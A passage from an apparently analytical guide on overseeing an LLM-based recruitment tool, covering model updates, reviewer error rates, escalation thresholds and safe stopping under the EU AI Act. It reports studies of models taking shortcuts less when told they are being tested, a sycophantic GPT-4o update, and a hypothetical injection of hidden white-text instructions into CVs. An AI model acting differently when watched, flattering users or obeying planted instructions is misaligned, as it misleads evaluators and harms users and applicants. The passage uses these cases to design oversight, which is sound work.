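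If a model suspects it is being tested, this can distort a comparison between two versions. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A customer comparing the two would therefore have measured an improvement of 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. The blogger calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

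Models also don't always score better when they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was not. A customer therefore can't correct for suspicion by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

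These studies involve agents that face warnings, obstacles or opportunities to cheat. A model's suspicion that it is being tested seems less likely to affect how it reads employment dates, so it matters most for tests of whether the tool stays within its purpose. The system provider can remove obvious clues, such as a file called "Test applicant 7", and mix fictional CVs into ordinary traffic. It should also keep comparing test results with live ones after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company similarly supplements fixed tests with monitoring and simulated deployment.

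### Why a more accurate model can make oversight worse

The tests so far measure the model alone, but the employer needs to know how many errors the model and the recruiter will let through together. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust it on them.

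In a game that tested the idea, online workers judged 150 objects with the help of an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

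After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares, players did better. If it introduced errors of a new kind, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. Players found out after each object whether they had been right. A recruiter who trusts a wrong summary may never find out, so she could take much longer to adapt. But the game gave players no way to use expertise, and an experienced recruiter may recognise some new errors at once.

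The recruitment tool can have the same problem. In a separate invented example, recruiters compare every summary with its CV. The old version makes an error in 10% of summaries, always a wrong date. The new version makes errors in 5%, but most of them are unfinished courses presented as qualifications, which recruiters are not used to checking for.

| Version and error | Share of summaries | Caught by recruiters | Missed, as a share of all summaries |
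|---|---|---|---|
| Old: wrong date | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| New: wrong date | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| New: unfinished course | 3% | 10% | 2.7% |
| New: both kinds | 5% | 38% | 3.1% |

The model makes half as many errors, yet the number that recruiters miss rises from 20 to 31 per 1,000 summaries. If *e*ₖ is the share of summaries with errors of kind *k* and *c*ₖ is the share of those that reviewers catch, the missed share is

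*M* = Σ *e*ₖ(1 − *c*ₖ)

The system provider can estimate *e*ₖ by testing the model, but *c*ₖ depends on the employer's recruiters. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, likewise objects to relying on performance tests of the updated model because they do not measure the people and the system working together.

Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

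*C* = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

In the example, assume that the unfinished courses are all on CVs the old version handled correctly, and that the remaining wrong dates are on CVs the old version also got wrong. The score is then 87 ÷ 90, or 97%, but it doesn't account for how much people trust the model in each kind of case. Bansal and colleagues have a stricter test that requires the new version to be right in every case where the person trusts the AI and the old version was right. The update fails this test on the unfinished courses, because recruiters trust the tool on qualifications.

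A developer can train a model for compatibility by penalizing new errors. Bansal and colleagues found that this often improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, though they tested it on small prediction models. A customer can't retrain a hosted model this way, so it has to prepare its reviewers instead.

### What reviewers need to be told and taught

Recruiters probably won't notice the change by themselves. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people each ran eight searches for matches to historical photographs, and each search used one of two facial recognition models, chosen at random. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, participants were right 49% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They noticed 57% of the real changes, but also reported a change in 62% of cases where there was none.

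The newer model was much better at finding correct matches, with a recall of 0.76 compared with 0.54, but the participants benefited far less. The share of available matches they identified rose from 56% to 63%, and they accepted about as many false matches as before.

Telling users only that a model is new isn't much better. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification site could switch between the two models for two weeks, knowing only that one was new. They formed conflicting theories about how the models worked. Some thought the old model gave more weight to headgear, and one suspected the new one could read text. One found the old model slower, although both took the same time.

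Earlier studies summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) suggest that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that even just telling users about an update can help restore their trust after failures. Such a notice may therefore restore trust that the new version's performance doesn't justify.

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for the inability to tell why a new version gives a different output for the same input. One remedy he considers is an "update card" that tells users how the system's performance, limitations and errors have changed. He warns that such cards are impractical if updates come every other day, may overload users and do not explain the model's reasoning. The last objection matters least to a recruiter, who needs to know where to look. For the update in the example, half a page could tell her:

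- which vacancies use the new version, and from what date
- that wrong dates are down from 10% to 2% of summaries but still need checking
- that 3% of summaries now present an unfinished course as a qualification, so she should look in the CV's education section for words such as "expected" or "in progress"
- what the new error looks like, with two real examples
- which kinds of CV nobody has tested with the new version

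Recruiters also need practice at catching the new errors, which involve unfinished courses. To bring the missed share back to its old level of 2%, they must catch at least 47% of these errors, since solving 0.4 + 3(1 − *c*) = 2 for the share caught, *c*, gives about 0.47. If they learn to catch 80%, the missed share falls to 1%.

One recruiter's practice session is too short to show that she has met the target. If she finds eight out of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could still be as low as 44%, so the employer should combine the results of several recruiters. The employer should also check that recruiters still find wrong dates. If they become less careful because these errors are now rare, and catch only half of them, the missed share from dates alone rises from 0.4% to 1%. A software rule that flags words such as "expected" in the education section might help more than training,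 and fatigue would not affect it.

### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Before approving the update, the employer also needs to know whether the system provider must reassess the tool under the AI Act. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. For a recruitment tool, the system provider normally does this assessment itself. According to Schnurr, the European Commission's general guide to product rules allows a provider to skip repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

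Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment.

It is not settled what happens when the provider of a recruitment tool replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Schnurr concludes that, if the replacement significantly affects the tool's accuracy, the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it or the allowance for learning systems covers it. That allowance fits poorly, because the change comes from swapping models, not from the tool learning. The provider has a better argument if its initial assessment specified which replacements it planned, which tests they would have to pass and how much results could change. A general statement that "the model may change" should not be enough, or the rule would have no effect.

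The high-risk requirements include human oversight, and in the worked example the update leaves recruiters mistaken about the tool's weaknesses. There is a good case that this affects compliance, even though the updated model makes fewer errors. Swapping the model could also end an older tool's exemption from the high-risk duties, which lasts only until the tool's design changes significantly.

Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could use the method in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The test there is whether a software update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. In the worked example, applying this test would at least draw attention to the new kind of error, which the average accuracy hides.

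The United States has a more developed arrangement for medical devices. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make the changes described in the plan without a new submission each time. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. These plans suit a manufacturer that retrains its own model. A company that builds on a hosted model can specify its tests in advance, but it can't describe changes that the model's provider hasn't decided on yet.

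Even a well-planned update to one system can cause problems in another that uses its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An update covered by a change control plan makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system may then work less well, although it has not changed, because its makers tested it with the old scores. An employer could have the same problem if its scheduling software automatically invites every applicant who scores above 70 and an update to the scoring model raises every score by five points.

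### The decision, staged release and the way back

Someone at the employer should have the authority to accept the update, refuse it or send it back for changes, and her name should be on the decision. She needs the results for each risk category, the list of new errors, the recruiters' practice results and the legal advice. Chishti and colleagues list the possible changes as adapting the prompt, revising the workflow or switching to a fallback, followed by another round of tests. In the worked example, she should hold the update until recruiters, or a software rule in their place, can catch at least 47% of the new errors.

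Her refusal has little effect if the system provider moves all its customers to the new version on the same day. The employer should therefore negotiate the right to stay on the old version until that version is retired.

A staged release limits the damage if the tests missed something. The employer could start with one vacancy, extend the new version to half of the vacancies after a week, then to the rest. It should not divide the applicants for a single vacancy between versions, because the ranking would then compare scores from two models. Hatherley describes a doctor who works at two hospitals with separately updated copies of the same system and gets different diagnoses from them for identical symptoms. A recruiter who switches between versions during the day would likewise have to remember two sets of weaknesses, so each recruiter should work with only one version at a time.

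The employer should decide in advance what would make it return to the old version, for instance if recruiters correct twice as many summaries as usual in a week. To make a return possible, the system provider has to keep the old prompt and settings along with the old model name, and test switching back once before release. Restoring the old version does not undo the rankings the new one has already produced, so the employer also needs a list of the affected applicants to reassess them.

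Model providers sometimes need to reverse their own updates. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article based on research by The Future Society, reports that ChatGPT told a user who said they had stopped taking their medication, "I am so proud of you".

### The cost of waiting

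Delaying an update also lets errors through. In the worked example, once recruiters can catch 80% of both kinds of error, they miss ten errors per 1,000 summaries with the new version and 20 with the old. With 1,000 applications a month, each further month on the old version lets through ten avoidable errors. Releasing the new version a month before the training is finished would let through 11 extra errors. It is therefore worth waiting for the training, but not for months of further tests that are unlikely to change the decision.

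Delaying an update is riskier when it contains a security fix. Suppose applicants discover they can raise their scores by hiding instructions to the model in white text on a CV, and only the new version ignores them. Staying on the old version then gives applicants who cheat an advantage over honest ones. Mohanty and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which people who avoided updates for fear of disruption ended up with more security vulnerabilities. Pinning delays only the fixes that depend on new weights, since the model provider can still repair its own servers.

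The Future Society's researchers examined 143 change logs from five developers, from October 2023 to January 2025, and found that only 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security. They judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, but that category is very broad and includes making a model available on new platforms.

The article recommends full risk assessments for updates that add capabilities or features, and simplified ones or none for minor improvements. That is sensible for regulators and model providers, but a customer should rely less on these categories, because an update that is minor for the model provider can still break the recruitment tool. The customer could instead run a short set of tests on every update, and continue to the full set only if the results differ by more than they normally do between runs.

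For an urgent security fix, the employer could cut the schedule from weeks to a day or two. The system provider would test the format, the attack the fix is meant to stop and a small sample of CVs, and the employer would release the new version for one vacancy first. Until the remaining tests were finished, recruiters would read the CVs in full before rejecting anyone. In the meantime, ordinary software could strip hidden text from the files, which might remove the urgency. Skipping the trial on one vacancy would be a mistake even in an emergency, because a faulty update can do widespread damage, as in 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

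## How much oversight, and where to put it

Under the European Commission's text of Article 14(3) of the AI Act, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of a high-risk system. The Act does not require an employer to have recruiters compare every summary with its CV, read every line of the request log and rerun the model's tests each morning, and few employers have the staff to do all that.

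### Proportionality under Article 14(3)

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, breaks risk down into the probability of harm and its severity. A wrong date in a CV summary is a greater risk if it happens more often or makes people miss out on better jobs. The tool becomes more autonomous if it starts to send rejections itself instead of ranking CVs for a recruiter. Context can matter more than risk or autonomy. A bad ranking does little harm if 12 people apply and the recruiter reads every CV, but with 200 applicants it can mean the recruiter never sees someone's CV.

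The article also divides the work between the system provider and the deployer. The provider can build measures into the tool where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a date rule and have the deployer's recruiters check flagged summaries. The provider has to identify these measures before it puts the tool on the market, so an employer can ask for the list before buying, along with the staff hours assumed for each one.

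### Whether opacity should raise the level of oversight

Opacity limits what anyone can know about the risk, though it is not one of the three factors. Suppose the tool makes a harmful error in eight of 400 test summaries. The best estimate of its harmful error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly 4%. An employer with no better information should staff its reviews for the higher figure, and can cut back once further tests narrow the range.

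Adding reviewers is not always the right response. It would do little for the recruitment scores, because a second recruiter could verify a score of 58 no better than the first. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, takes a better approach in its non-binding guide to Article 14. It argues that, other things being equal, the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding the verification and governance it needs. For the scores, that would mean testing pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, or not using scores at all.

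Canada's federal government includes opacity when it scores the risk of automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire that assigns each system to one of four impact levels. The level determines how much people must be involved in the decisions, along with other requirements. Questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, contribute at most 15 of the 169 risk points. This low weight seems reasonable because the effects on people should count for more.

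Under the tool's instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is harder to defend, because a department that knows little about a hosted model could end up with a lower impact level than one that asked and received a worrying answer. An unanswered question should count as a risk until someone has investigated it.

Customers can also try to make these systems less opaque. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the government retains the right to access and test proprietary components, including every released version, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. A single employer is unlikely to get such terms from a large model provider, but it might get a test account from the company that sells it the recruitment tool.

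### Checking every decision or only some

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop who approves every action, even at high volumes, because some effects on people's rights are hard to undo. In its insulin pump example, a doctor validates each proposed dose before the patient takes it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the overseer in Article 14 is someone who can intervene from outside, not a necessary part of each decision. Done well, this could protect people better than having a person in every decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, seems to demand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a practical reason. Having a person in every decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high.

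For most recruitment, the second view is more convincing. A wrong insulin dose can kill within hours, whereas an employer can put an applicant back on the list until it fills the job. It makes sense to have a person approve every final rejection, but a recruiter who has to approve 10,000 summaries a month will soon stop reading them.

### Three categories in the draft standard

European standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published on 7 August, is the German edition of prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight. The public enquiry ran until 7 October, so the final text may differ. Older guidance, such as *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) from VDE, a German engineering association, refers readers to Part 1 of the series instead.

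The full draft is on sale, but its free table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure. The examples below apply these categories to the recruitment tool, taking their names in the ordinary sense.

| Category | When a person gets involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | After the output or decision | An analyst checks last month's summaries |
| Alert-triggered intervention | When a signal calls for it | A recruiter opens a CV because a date rule failed |
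| Continuous monitoring | Throughout operation | Someone watches a live system and can halt it |

Other headings cover the time available to react, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. The section on deployers' measures includes the heading "Limitations on residual risk", which suggests a limit on how much risk a provider can leave for its customers' staff to catch. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector, so an employer will still have to work out how many recruiters it needs.

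### How many errors remain after review

The earlier formula for the share of errors that oversight removes left out the number of outputs and any deadlines. With both included, the number of harmful errors that remain is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d* × *r*)

where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the share with a harmful error, *c* the share of those errors that reach a reviewer, *d* the chance that she detects one, and *r* the chance that the correction works in time. (The letter *r* previously stood for recognition, which is now *d*.)

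Suppose a larger employer uses the tool for 10,000 summaries a month, with *e* = 2%, *d* = 0.6, *r* = 0.95 and three minutes per review. These figures are invented. Without review, there would be 200 harmful errors a month.

| Review | *c* | Hours a month | Errors left | Hours per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.1 | 50 | 189 | 4.4 |
| Flagged 20%, containing 70% of errors | 0.7 | 100 | 120 | 1.3 |
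| Everything | 1 | 500 | 86 | 4.4 |

Random review is useful for measuring errors, but it is an inefficient way to correct them. With good flags, reviewers correct three and a half times as many errors per hour as they do with random review. Extending review from the flagged fifth to everything takes another 400 hours and corrects only 34 more errors, at almost 12 hours each.

Full review could even leave more errors than review of the flagged fifth. The table assumes that recruiters stay equally alert, but if reading all 10,000 summaries lowered *d* from 0.6 to below 0.42, full review would miss more errors. Recruiters also introduce errors into some correct summaries, which the formula ignores. If they did so in one correct summary in 200, full review would add 49 errors and review of the flagged fifth about nine. The total would then be 135 errors with full review and 129 with review of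 the flagged fifth.

A second reader for the flagged summaries may be a better use of staff, if neither reader sees the other's verdict. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS paper discussed earlier, calls this the parallel form of a "four-eyes" check. If two readers each catch 60% and miss errors independently, together they catch 84%. That leaves 88 errors after 200 hours of work, almost as few as a single full review. In practice, both will tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the gain will be smaller.

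### Making fewer errors or narrowing the use

Lowering the error rate helps with every summary, including those nobody checks. If the system provider copied dates directly from the CV and this halved *e* to 1%, reviewing the flagged fifth would leave 60 errors instead of 120, provided the flags still caught 70% of the errors. With no review, 100 errors would remain, which is still fewer than the 120 left after reviewing the flagged fifth at the old error rate.

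The employer can get a similar result by using the tool less. If two-column CVs make up 15% of applications but account for 60% of the harmful errors, the employer can take those 1,500 CVs out of the tool and have recruiters read them in full, at five minutes each. The other 8,500 summaries contain 80 errors, and checking a flagged fifth of them leaves 48. If recruiters make harmful mistakes on 1% of the CVs they read by hand, that adds 15, bringing the total to 63. The work takes 210 hours, less than half as long as reviewing every summary, and leaves fewer errors.

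CEN-CENELEC's draft likewise has a section on a "hierarchy of risk control". In product safety, that term generally means removing a hazard before relying on people to cope with it. Employers may be tempted to rely on a reviewer first, because adding one is easier than persuading a vendor to change its software.

### Deadlines, overload and actions that nobody can stop

A correct review helps only if it happens before the rejection goes out. Suppose the tool sends rejections every night but recruiters take two days to work through the flags, so that *r* falls from 0.95 to 0.3. Reviewing the flagged fifth would then leave about 175 errors instead of 120. Holding rejections for three days would avoid most of the additional errors without extra staff.

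The 2,000 flags a month average about 95 per working day, or nearly five hours of work, but there might be 300 on the day after a popular vacancy closes, which would take 15 hours. The employer should decide beforehand how to handle such days. It can postpone the shortlist or borrow a trained colleague, but it should not let recruiters clear the queue at 30 seconds a summary. It also needs a rule for conflicts, such as when two reviewers disagree or a recruiter's own vacancies compete with her review work.

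Some actions happen too fast for a person to stop. An assistant with access to company email could invite six applicants before anyone had read the first invitation. The employer can sometimes slow the action down, for instance by holding messages as drafts until the next morning. Otherwise, it has to rely on anticipatory oversight. Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14, partly because the logs let people monitor the system for anomalies. Whether a regulator would agree probably depends on how much harm the system can do between inspections.

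### Sampling what the flags miss

In the example, 60 of the 200 errors are in the 8,000 unflagged summaries, and only a random sample will show whether that number is growing. If an analyst checks 200 unflagged summaries a month and also detects 60% of errors, she will find about one a month on average, and none in roughly four months out of ten. Over a year she will find about 11, so the sample can reveal a slow trend but not a sudden fault.

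TechDispatch notes that sampling usually happens after the harm has occurred and doesn't help people whose cases aren't selected. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with higher sampling rates where the risk or the system's uncertainty is greater. The employer might therefore check one in 40 summaries of ordinary CVs, but half the summaries of CVs in a layout the tool has only recently started to handle.

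A Canadian system is an example of light oversight. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts old employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The department can then close those where it expects no change in benefits. The system has the lowest impact level, which allows decisions without direct human involvement. Staff check a random sample of the claims with no expected change, and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it.

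The department reports 90% accuracy in identifying claims with no change. It says the worst case is someone entitled to a higher benefit whose claim the model classes as unchanged. That person may not know to enquire, so the spot checks matter more than the enquiries.

### Thresholds for escalation

Reviewers need to know when a series of errors is no longer routine. In the example, recruiters check about 500 flagged summaries a week and usually correct 21. Chance alone would produce a week with 30 or more corrections about twice a year. At 30, an analyst should look for a common cause, and at 42, double the usual number, the employer should suspend the automatic ranking.

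Too few corrections are also a warning, because ten or fewer in a week could mean either that the tool has improved or that recruiters have stopped checking. Planting errors among real cases can show whether recruiters still catch them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests another kind of trigger, an automatic alert when a measure of fairness between groups passes a set limit. An employer could use one to catch a fall in the share of Polish applicants who reach the shortlist, even if every summary looked fine.

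Some events should lead to escalation the first time they happen, such as a manager going beyond the tool's purpose by using a score to set someone's pay. For each trigger, the employer should name a person to receive the alert and a deputy, and set a deadline for one of them to respond.

### Who has a reason to check

If a recruiter's time costs €30 an hour, each three-minute check costs €1.50. At an error rate of 2%, checking a random summary prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.0114, harmful errors, so preventing one costs about €132. If a harmful error costs the employer €200 in worse hires and complaints, and costs the applicant €1,000, the employer has a financial reason to check. If a better model halves the error rate, preventing one harmful error costs about €263. The employer would then save money by not checking, even though that €263 would prevent a combined loss of €1,200 to the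 employer and applicant.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) reaches this conclusion with a more general economic model. A user can pay to check an AI system's recommendation and detects a hallucination with some probability. Making the user liable for harm to others gives the user the right incentive to check, but weakens the developer's incentive to make the system accurate. The economists therefore favour user liability only where it leads to checking that matters. They also find that when people become better at supervising, the developer may respond by making the system less accurate than it should be.

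The model is theoretical and assumes that users buy directly from the developer, not through a system provider, but the risk it describes still applies to contracts for hosted tools. An employer that promises to check everything may make its supplier less careful. The employer should therefore also insist on a maximum error rate in tests, with a refund or a right to end the contract if the tool exceeds it.

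A recruiter's incentives matter too. She bears none of the applicant's loss and may annoy her manager by delaying a shortlist. The employer should set aside protected time for review in her schedule and have someone other than the hiring manager assess her reviews.

### Letting applicants correct the record

Suppose the employer shows every applicant the summary of their CV and allows two days for corrections. The payroll applicant would see at once that the tool had taken five years off her experience. If 30% of the people affected by the 120 remaining errors respond, and the employer corrects 95% of the errors they report in time, 86 errors are left, the same as with full review. If 500 people ask for a correction and each request takes three minutes, the extra work is 25 hours instead of 400.

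The response rate is invented, and it would probably be lower among people who lack confidence or read the language poorly. Some applicants would also try to improve on their CVs, so a recruiter has to check each request against the original. But this is the only measure here that uses the knowledge of the applicant, who has the most to lose, and it needs no information from the model provider.

A right to an explanation applies after the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer to be able to explain the main elements of a decision to someone affected by it. The employer could tell the applicant that she ranked 41st partly because the tool counted two years of payroll work, which is enough for her to contest the result. In Canada, federal departments must provide ways to challenge an automated decision at every impact level.

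An appeal should go to a recruiter who did not make the original decision, who reads the CV before seeing the score, and who has the power to reopen the shortlist. If the job has already gone to someone else, the employer can't offer it to the applicant, but it can correct the record and consider them for the next vacancy.

### Stopping safely

Article 14 requires a way to halt the system "in a safe state", and the draft standard has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. If the recruitment tool had to be stopped halfway through a vacancy, a safe stop would hide the scores for that vacancy, hold all rejections, queue new applications and list everyone the tool had already affected. Just switching the tool off would not be safe, because if it had scored 120 of 200 applicants, a recruiter might take the other 80 for weak candidates.

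When an AI system is stopped, people have to take over its work. AESIA's guide combines immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan to restore the process that the system supported. For an employer that screens 10,000 CVs a month, reading them at five minutes each takes 833 hours, or about 40 hours per working day. Eight recruiters who can each spare two and a half hours a day would cover half of that.

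It can extend closing dates, start with the vacancies that close first, or temporarily bring in trained staff. If it still can't read every CV, it should read a random sample, because choosing by the old scores would mean still relying on the faulty tool. Recruiters' regular practice without the tool will show whether the five-minute estimate is realistic.

### When the use should not go ahead

CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The system provider and the employer therefore have to set a limit themselves, and should do so before they see the test results.

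A sensible starting point for the limit is the error rate of recruiters working without the tool. Suppose they make harmful mistakes on 1.5% of CVs, or 150 a month. The 120 errors left after review of the flagged fifth are within that limit. But if 60 of the 120 affect the 1,000 applicants with Polish CVs, the error rate for that group is 6%, four times the recruiters' rate without the tool. The employer should then stop using the tool for Polish CVs, even though the overall error rate is within the limit.

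Some uses should not start at all. TechDispatch gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example of a system to reject outright instead of relying on reviewers. A recruiter has no source against which to check a claim that an applicant seemed dishonest on video. For tools whose output people can check, the employer should still not go ahead if any of these is true:

- corrections would usually come too late, and the harm is hard to reverse
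- nobody at the employer has the authority to stop the tool
- the manual fallback exists only on paper
- the employer could not find out within a few days that the model had changed
- staff could not tell a rejected applicant what the decision was based on

### An allocation for the recruitment tool

The table shows one way to divide the work for 10,000 applications a month. The hours and thresholds are invented, and a real employer would replace them with its own measurements.

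| | Hallucination | Scope drift | Behaviour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in limits | Software checks dates and names in every summary | Software rejects requests without a vacancy and applicant number | The system provider pins the version and tests every update |
| Continuous monitoring | Recruitment manager watches the review queue | IT staff watch for attempts to open personnel files or send messages | System provider's analyst follows the canary prompts |
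| Alert-triggered intervention | Recruiters check the flagged 20% before rejections go out; applicants can correct their summaries | The person who approves new uses rules on blocked requests | Analyst reruns failed canaries and tells the employer the same day |
| Retrospective review | Employer's analyst checks 200 random unflagged summaries a month | Employer's analyst reads the request log and asks managers what they relied on | Both analysts compare corrections by model version and type of CV |
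| Escalate if | Recruiters make 30 corrections in a week | Anyone uses a score for pay or promotion | Canaries still fail when rerun |
| Stop if | Recruiters make 42 corrections in a week | The tool sends a message or opens a file without permission | An untested version is in live use |
| Safe state | Hide scores, hold rejections, read CVs by hand | Cut off the tool's access and review the decisions affected | Return to the tested version or, if it is gone, read CVs by hand |
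| Hours a month | 135 | 10 | 15 |

One senior person at the employer, with a deputy, should be able to order any of the three stops without asking the hiring managers or the system provider. Recruiters should be able to hold a single vacancy while they wait for that person's decision.

Oversight takes 160 hours a month in total, about a third of what full review would take. Most of that time goes on hallucination, because checking summaries takes time for every applicant, while blocking a forbidden use or testing a new version covers thousands of applicants at once. If the employer could spare only 100 hours, it should use the tool for fewer vacancies rather than cut the 25 hours spent on scope drift and behaviour change. That cut would save little time and leave the employer relying on error rates that may no longer apply.

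## Testing whether the oversight works

The larger employer spends 135 hours a month checking summaries, which is worthwhile only if recruiters catch about 60% of the errors in what they check. The 60% figure was an assumption, and the employer can't confirm it by counting reviewers, approvals or overrides.

### Why an override rate proves little

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager who "rubber-stamped" the rejection of every candidate the software had marked red. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

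A high approval rate is harder to interpret, because a reviewer of a very good tool should nearly always agree with it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's earlier advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

A low override rate has the same problem. Suppose recruiters at two employers each review 1,000 summaries and change 20 of them, an override rate of 2%.

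| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong summaries that recruiters corrected | 20 | 15 |
| Correct summaries that recruiters made wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong summaries after review | 0 | 90 |

Employer A has a good tool and excellent reviewers, and employer B has a bad tool and reviewers who miss most of its errors, but their logs look the same. The ICO's *Human review* recommends recording the reason for each override. This would let employer B discover the five harmful changes but not the 85 errors that its reviewers missed.

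Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 3% of summaries are wrong, a recruiter who approves everything unread is right 97% of the time. A recruiter who catches 60% of the errors but wrongly queries 10% of the sound summaries is right only 89% of the time, even though only she is checking the summaries.

### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. In the first, an auditor would use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In the second, an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode them correctly.

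Checklists require few resources, but an organisation can satisfy every item without its oversight being effective. Langer and colleagues add that nobody can write a complete checklist, since the possible items, such as the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift, are endless. Empirical tests provide evidence of whether oversight works, but they need time and people trained in running studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them.

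With both methods, a fairness test may have no agreed right answer, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Both methods also need concrete standards, since without them almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if the organisation justifies it afterwards.

The researchers suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This would miss the manager who rejects every candidate marked red, because she could clearly pass the checklist with a training certificate and a working stop button. Running a small empirical test every time would be safer. This is also feasible for CV summaries, since 300 test files at three minutes each take 15 hours. The system provider could prepare the files once for all its customers, which would help small employers that have no compliance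 staff.

### Hits, false alarms and the response threshold

Signal detection theory, which came from perception research, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers. In a hypothetical test, the employer's recruiters review 200 sound summaries and 100 seeded with known errors to see whether the recruiters catch them.

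| | Recruiter queries the summary | Recruiter approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded error | 60 hits | 40 misses |
| Sound summary | 20 false alarms | 180 correct approvals |

The hit rate *H* is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%. The false-alarm rate *F* is 10%. A false alarm makes the recruiter look at the CV again, and does further harm only if the recruiter then changes a correct summary.

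Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

With this many test files, the true value could plausibly be between 1.2 and 1.9. Recruiters who queried 60% of all files at random would also catch 60 of the 100 errors, but would query 120 of the 200 sound summaries, so their sensitivity would be zero. If the test included no sound summaries, the two groups would score the same.

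The response threshold, or criterion, measures how much evidence people need before they raise a query:

*c* = −½[Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)] = −½(0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.5

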